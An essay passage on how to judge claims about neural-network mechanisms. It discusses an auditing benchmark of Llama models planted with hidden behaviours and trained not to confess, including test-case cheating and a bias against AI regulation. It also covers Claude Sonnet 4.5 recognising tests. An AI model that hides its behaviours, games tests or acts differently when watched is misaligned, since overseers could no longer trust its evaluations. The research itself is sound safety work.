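Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. These included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and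 ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up conversations, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
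| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the network's internals. Tools that do use them helped with some models. In models trained on documents, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent when the training against confessing was weaker. When that training was stronger, they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

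Sparse autoencoders made little difference on average but occasionally helped a lot. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, and 14 or 15 of 16 with each of three other tools.

These rates depend on the agent as well as the tool. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that recognised the test cases. The autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have followed up on those features, so the results don't show that the autoencoder missed the behaviour.

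The benchmark also measures detection much better than false findings. An agent can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, and sensible guesses might sometimes match a behaviour by luck. Comparing tools with ordinary chat shows which ones help, but not how much of the 35.5 per cent is luck. Researchers could estimate that by running the same agent on models with nothing planted in them and counting how often its guesses match one of the 14 behaviours.

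### Are planted mechanisms like natural ones?

Planting a behaviour in a model also leaves traces of the training. Asking a model to continue a text worked best on those that had learned their behaviour from documents, where the success rate reached 86.6 per cent. The tool and the training had the same format, so the agent may have been recovering the documents more than detecting the behaviour. Something similar happened with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had it write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which exposed the behaviour.

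The agent succeeded on 51.3 per cent of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent with the hardest, averaged over all the tools. The two groups had the same behaviours and differed only in their training. In the example of 60 findings with a background of 45, those detection rates would give estimates of 29 and 68 real features. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of model, because nobody knows which kind is most like a future model that develops a problem on its own.

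They also suspect that their models are easier to audit than natural cases. Fine-tuning for one narrow purpose changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, whereas a behaviour that emerges in ordinary training may be spread more widely. Planted circuits have a similar weakness, because programmers write tidy sequences of steps and would have little reason to include the backup heads and counterweights that researchers found in GPT-2.

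If planted mechanisms are easier to find than natural ones, the detection rate of one half measured on them is an upper limit for natural mechanisms. The estimate of 30 real features is then a lower limit, provided the background estimate is right. But planted mechanisms may not be easier to find in models trained to hide what they are doing, since most natural mechanisms did not come from such training.

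The chess transformers avoid part of this difficulty because nobody planted the board in them. They learned to represent it because it helped them predict moves, and researchers could check that representation against the rules of the game. This gives a known answer about what information a naturally trained network holds, but not about the steps by which the network uses it. The small networks that learned modular addition come closer to providing both answers, but researchers still disagree about whether even these networks use the Clock algorithm.

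## What would let a claim about a network's mechanism count as settled

Interpretability researchers have no agreed standard for accepting an explanation. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says the field lacks accepted ways to measure whether an explanation is faithful, complete or useful. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires an explanation to describe real parts of the model, give causal steps and be open to refutation. These requirements specify what kind of claim to make, but not how much testing is enough.

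The physicists in Galison's cases had no written standard either, but the arguments that survived in physics have much in common. When later researchers overturned a claim about a network, it was usually because the claim lacked something those arguments had.

### Eight criteria

The cases suggest eight criteria. Researchers have already proposed some of them for neural networks, and the rest are inferences from the physics.

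1. The claim has a stated scope: which network, which inputs and which behaviour. This is an inference from the muon. The experiments of 1937 supported a new particle of intermediate mass, but not its identification as Yukawa's.
2. Each rival explanation on a list has a measured size. This is an inference from Gargamelle's work on neutrons and cosmic rays.
3. The same selection rules apply to the signal and the control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposed this for networks, with randomised copies as the control.
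4. The result is stable under reasonable changes. The term is Galison's, and Miller and colleagues made a similar demand of circuits when they varied the ablation.
5. Methods with different errors agree. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, recommend a published framework that asks for several complementary kinds of evidence. The stress on different errors comes from E1A, which identified muons in three ways.
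6. The explanation correctly predicts new cases. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose this test in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).
7. Researchers fix their thresholds before they see the result. This is an inference from blind analysis and from Einstein and de Haas, who stopped when their answer looked right.
8. The claim comes with a statement of what it leaves unexplained. Compact proofs already do this for small networks, because every unexplained part weakens the guarantee.

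A narrow claim can meet a criterion that a broader version of the same claim fails, so the scope has to come first.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

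The researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's layers of simple units. This second network has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers used it to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how strongly the active features affect one another and the answer. They sorted related features by hand into groups with labels such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

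The graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on Haiku itself. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "capital" features, the "Texas" features stayed about the same. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

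They claim only that the model reasons in two steps in this example, with a shortcut operating alongside, and they describe their case studies as existence proofs. It would take much more evidence to show that language models generally answer such questions in two steps.

### How large are the rival explanations?

The most obvious rival explanation is a memorised shortcut to Austin that bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found this shortcut in the graph, but we don't know how much it contributes to the answer. Swapping Texas for California doesn't settle this, because the model can output "Sacramento" even when the shortcut contributes more than the route through Texas. Suppose the route through Texas adds 3 points to Austin's score and the shortcut adds 2. After a swap at equal strength, Sacramento has 3 points and Austin has 2, so the model outputs "Sacramento". If the route through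 Texas adds only 2 points and the shortcut adds 3, the same swap leaves Austin ahead. But doubling the strength of the California features gives Sacramento 4 points to Austin's 3, so the model outputs "Sacramento" again.

Researchers who raise the strength until the answer changes will therefore see "Sacramento" in both cases. Lindsey and colleagues needed stronger injections for swaps that inserted a place other than a US state. The swaps show that the state features affect the answer, but not that these features matter more than the shortcut.

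Another rival explanation is general damage to the network. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested for this in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They took one city from each of the 50 states and tried to turn each state's answer into each of the other 49, for a total of 2,450 swaps. For each swap, they suppressed the features labelled with the original place and amplified those labelled with the new one. As a control, they did the same with random sets of the same number of features in the same layers. They also tried three other kinds of question.

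| Question | Swaps | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a picture | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For the capitals, they also tried the features with the most influence in the graph, whatever their labels, and 4.2 per cent of those swaps succeeded. General damage therefore explains very few of the successes in Gemma. It explains the loss of the original answer much better, since random features suppressed that answer more than the labelled ones did in three of the four domains. The disappearance of "Austin" after an intervention is therefore only weak evidence for a mechanism, and a change to "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence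 because random damage hardly ever produces the particular answer that the explanation predicts.

### Selection and stability

For each swap, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features, searched for a better strength when the default failed, and counted the best result. They gave the random sets the same kind of search. Giving only the labelled features these extra chances to succeed would have been a serious flaw.

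The 72.8 per cent still overstates the evidence for two steps. Some of the combinations include features for the new capital, and amplifying "say Sacramento" could produce "Sacramento" even in a model that never represents the state. Changing only the state features is a stricter test, which Lindsey and colleagues ran in Haiku. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) ran a similar test in Gemma-2-2B in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. Suppressing only the features for the intermediate place made the right capital less likely, and doubling them made it more likely.

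The result is fairly stable when different people or programs group the features. With Dallas as the target, Birardi and Paulo's automatic groups redirected the answer for 40 of the other 49 states, and human-labelled groups for the target did so for 38. The random control redirected none. The automatic grouping contained 458 features and the human one contained 21.

It is less stable when the strength changes. Most successes came at strengths near 2.4 or 6.9, well below the default of 20. Birardi and Paulo also say they did not test how much their results depend on the exact thresholds they used to sort features.

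### Agreement and new cases

If the Texas step were an error introduced by the imitation network, a method that doesn't use such a network should fail to find it. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked directly with the simple units of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and grouped them automatically by what affected them and what they affected. Their groups included "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". They also report that earlier hand analyses of Haiku and Llama had found very similar steps. The Texas step is therefore unlikely to be an error peculiar to the imitation network.

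But both methods assume that attention patterns stay fixed while they trace effects through the rest of the network. Gargamelle's separate studies of neutrons also had the weakness of sharing an assumption. Birardi and Paulo partly tested the assumption about attention by letting it respond during their swaps. Most swaps between states still worked, and they suspect that attention accounts for some of the failures.

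Patel and colleagues looked for the intermediate step in 100 new prompts, half about US states and half about countries. Their program found a group of features for the right state or country in 97. They checked the other three by hand. In two, the program had missed features that were present, and in the third, the graph contained none.

This is an impressive result, but it lacks a control. The program used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to label the groups. GPT-5 mini's input included the prompt and Gemma's most likely answers, so a question about Dallas could have biased it toward the label "Texas". Running the program on prompts that mention Dallas but have nothing to do with its state would show how often it finds a "Texas" group anyway.

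Some predictions also failed. Swaps rarely worked when the target was Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska. Birardi and Paulo think this is because Gemma already gives those states' capitals a low probability. They are less sure why paintings did so badly, and say the fault could lie in their method, the graphs or the features.

### Thresholds and what remains

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions, so they could not rename a feature to suit the result. They did not preregister their hypotheses or make a blind comparison. They also chose examples that had worked, and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. This selection barely weakens a claim that two-step recall exists, but it would badly weaken a claim about how common it is.

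Birardi and Paulo adjusted their sorting rules on a few pilot graphs and froze them before running 44,596 interventions. Their standard for success was lenient, because the model's continuation only had to contain the first piece of the new answer.

Both teams report what they leave out. Lindsey and colleagues add "error nodes" to their graphs for whatever the imitation fails to reproduce, and warn that even their successful cases capture only a small part of the mechanism. Birardi and Paulo report that in Gemma's Dallas graph, their groups carry 53 per cent of the influence that flows from the prompt to the answer, and the human-labelled groups carry 30 per cent. Some of the rest is probably routine, such as features that respond to any question about a place, but the remainder is large enough to include a strong shortcut.

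By these criteria, the narrow claim is settled: on this prompt, Haiku's answer depends partly on features that represent Texas. The main reservation is that the control was measured in a different model, but general damage to Haiku would be very unlikely to produce the predicted capital. The evidence that Gemma represents the intermediate place on most such prompts is strong, and the main thing missing is the control. In all three models, it is still unknown whether the answer depends mostly on the two-step route.

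### When many explanations pass the same tests

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual standards single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to do this:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas always give the same output, but they use different intermediate steps. The network was small enough for the researchers to list every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly when run alone. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logical steps in about 536 consistent ways, which makes 45,543 explanations in all.

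They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that might implement each one. They tested each place by *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching. A match is perfect if every intervention changes the output as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 by the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Every network had more than one circuit interpretation.

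XOR is an especially hard case for the criteria because it has only four possible inputs. A unit that is either on or off can follow just 16 patterns across four inputs, so an interpretation can easily fit by luck. There are also no new inputs on which to test a prediction. The researchers added random noise, but this did not remove the problem. Training the network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. But having more inputs does not solve the problem by itself. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

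Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help much either. It could not narrow the explanations down to one in these experiments, and it would be odd to reject a completely different account because it used one more unit. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules that require an explanation to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They also consider accepting several explanations if each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it.

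Accepting several surviving accounts is reasonable if researchers claim only what those accounts have in common. For example, researchers disagree about whether modular-addition networks use a Clock or a Pizza algorithm, but both accounts need the same few frequencies, so that part of the claim is safe. Gargamelle's physicists did much the same in their 1973 paper, which left open the cause of their events.

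### A map that fits any network

Interchange interventions come from a theory called *causal abstraction*. Under this theory, a network carries out an algorithm if some map connects the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on one have the matching effect on the other. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map, such a map exists for almost any network and any algorithm that solve the same task.

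The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can lead to every output. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from the activations, look up what the algorithm would do, and set new activations that produce the matching output. The map therefore does all the computing that researchers would credit to the network.

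Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used the name-completion task and a simple algorithm whose one variable records the order in which the two names appear. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched Pythia language models perfectly even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task.

The usual remedy is to allow only *linear* maps, which form weighted sums of the activations, so they can compute much less on their own. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also learn part of the task.

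The restriction to linear maps is safe only if networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that nobody has found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do have such variables. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers who search with linear maps will mostly find linear variables. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether to restrict the maps. Where there is no good reason to expect linear storage, they suggest weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

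Two of the eight criteria would have shown the flexible map's flaws without any assumption about storage. The random networks scored 100 per cent under the same rules, so background could account for the whole signal. The map also failed on new cases, since it worked on unseen sentences with familiar names but did badly on sentences with names absent from its training data.

The Dallas finding is much less vulnerable to this problem. The features came from a network trained to imitate Haiku in general, and nobody adjusted them to make the swaps succeed. The researchers could choose only which features to change and how strongly. In Gemma, swaps using random features rarely succeeded, even with a similar amount of choice.

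### Stopping when an explanation is useful

Nanda and colleagues think researchers should often stop much earlier. They report that their team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because progress disappointed them. They now prefer to judge work by a *proxy task*, a measurable problem that stands in for one they expect to matter in future systems. They also advise trying the simplest methods first.

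Nanda and colleagues' main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent because the model had become good at recognising them. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the measured rate rose to about 8 per cent. They found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues argue that the researchers understood enough, even though they understood little of what was happening inside the model.

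Nanda and colleagues also report that for much of 2024 they measured progress on sparse autoencoders by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, but this showed little about whether the method was useful. They learned more from testing a prediction, which mostly failed, that a classifier built on a few sparse features would perform better on unfamiliar data.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argued the opposite that month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares current practice to looking for a bug by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer, whereas a debugger shows the whole state and exposes wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning, and that future AI systems will probably look very different from today's.

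Gao accepts that no one can define full understanding precisely, but thinks researchers can still measure progress towards it. In one test, researchers replace a model's activations with values calculated from the explanation and check whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, which Gao sees as a reason to use stricter tests over time. Gao cites OpenAI's sparse models as evidence of progress. In these models, about half a dozen units and attention channels can explain a simple behaviour, whereas the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. The comparison is not quite fair, since OpenAI trained its models to be easy to interpret.

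A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that anyone could reach full understanding, because being certain of even one answer about a network would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it changes the answer. Galison's endless list of possible disturbances poses the same problem. The commenter added that backup heads and negative heads make even approximate arguments difficult in practice.

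A commenter on the DeepMind proposal raised a different objection, that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theory in advance. A later essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, criticises keeping interpretability tools while judging them by a downstream measure. It argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the measure. That seems too strict, because a failed prediction can serve both aims, as the failed prediction about sparse features did.

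In 2026 some researchers made more modest claims for these methods. Patel and colleagues treat attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses. Birardi and Paulo say in their revised paper that their method cannot fully identify a mechanism.

Usefulness is a good reason to stop working on a problem, but it does not settle a claim about a mechanism. The Sonnet result supports only the claim that subtracting a certain direction raises the rate of misaligned behaviour in certain tests. Whether that direction represents awareness of being tested is a separate question, and Nanda and colleagues say that ruling out side effects is a core difficulty. If random directions of the same strength raised the rate to 5 per cent, only 3 of the 8 points could be attributed to awareness. Even someone who only wants a useful tool has to measure the effect of random directions.

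### Showing that a mechanism is absent

Some of the most important claims about networks are negative, such as the claim that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users. A failed search supports such a claim only to the extent that the search would have found the mechanism if it existed. Maxwell's apparatus of 1861, for example, could not have shown the effect he was looking for.

Suppose researchers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model contains a certain mechanism. They search for it and find nothing. If their method detects the mechanism 98 per cent of the time when it is there, the chance that the model contains it falls to about 0.2 per cent. If the detection rate is only 25 per cent, the calculation is

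(0.1 × 0.75)/(0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) = 0.077

and the chance falls only from 10 to 7.7 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues say the same of their own method. They write that a failure to find problems would be only a "very modest update" against the idea that a model is dangerous.

When the question is how often a model uses a mechanism, researchers should report an upper limit. If they find no sign of it in 100 random prompts, and the method detects it at rate d, the largest share f still compatible with the result at the usual 95 per cent level comes from

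(1 − df)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

The value of f is about 3 per cent when the detection rate is 98 per cent, and about 12 per cent when it is 25 per cent. At the lower rate, the model could use the mechanism on up to one prompt in eight even though the search found no cases.

Patel and colleagues' figures give a detection rate of 97 out of 99, or 98 per cent, for intermediate places in the graph. The rate for places in the model could be lower, because they had cut each graph down to its 40 to 80 most influential features. One prompt's graph had no features for the intermediate place, but the model may still have had some that were too weak to survive the cut. The same rate would not apply to an unfamiliar mechanism, because GPT-5 mini would have no known target to search for, or to a mechanism that a model had learned to hide.

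An upper limit is reliable only if the experimenters know what fraction of the events they would detect. In November 1973, E1A's draft paper put the neutral-current ratio at 0.05 ± 0.05. The group's final value was 0.20, which is more than two standard deviations above the draft's estimate. The group had underestimated punchthrough, so it did not know how many neutral-current events it was missing.

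### Where physicists had it easier, and where they did not

Physicists could often calculate a background from theories and measurements that other people had already tested, as they did for Gargamelle's neutrons. No comparable theory predicts how often a random set of features will turn one answer into another, so Birardi and Paulo had to measure the rate for each kind of question. It ranged from 0 to 7.6 per cent.

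Physicists also knew from theory roughly how large an effect to expect. By 1973 they had a predicted minimum for the neutral-current ratio, so they could tell whether an experiment was sensitive enough. Interpretability researchers seldom have such a number. Physicists could also assume that muons in Illinois and Geneva were the same, but two networks of the same design can learn the same task in different ways, as Wu and colleagues' hundred networks did.

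Interpretability researchers can repeat a calculation exactly, change a single value and see what changes, whereas no physicist could take a recorded collision, remove one neutron and run it again. They can also run as many controls as their computing resources allow. Gargamelle's physicists needed about two months of proton tests and analysis to check one assumption about cascades, while Birardi and Paulo could trace and label a graph on a single graphics processor in under half an hour.

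These advantages depend on access to the network. Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers have studied the Dallas question mainly in Gemma and Llama. In those models, they could measure the shortcut directly. They would replace the state features at exactly their normal strength, leave the city and capital features alone, and count how often the answer matches the new state rather than the original city.
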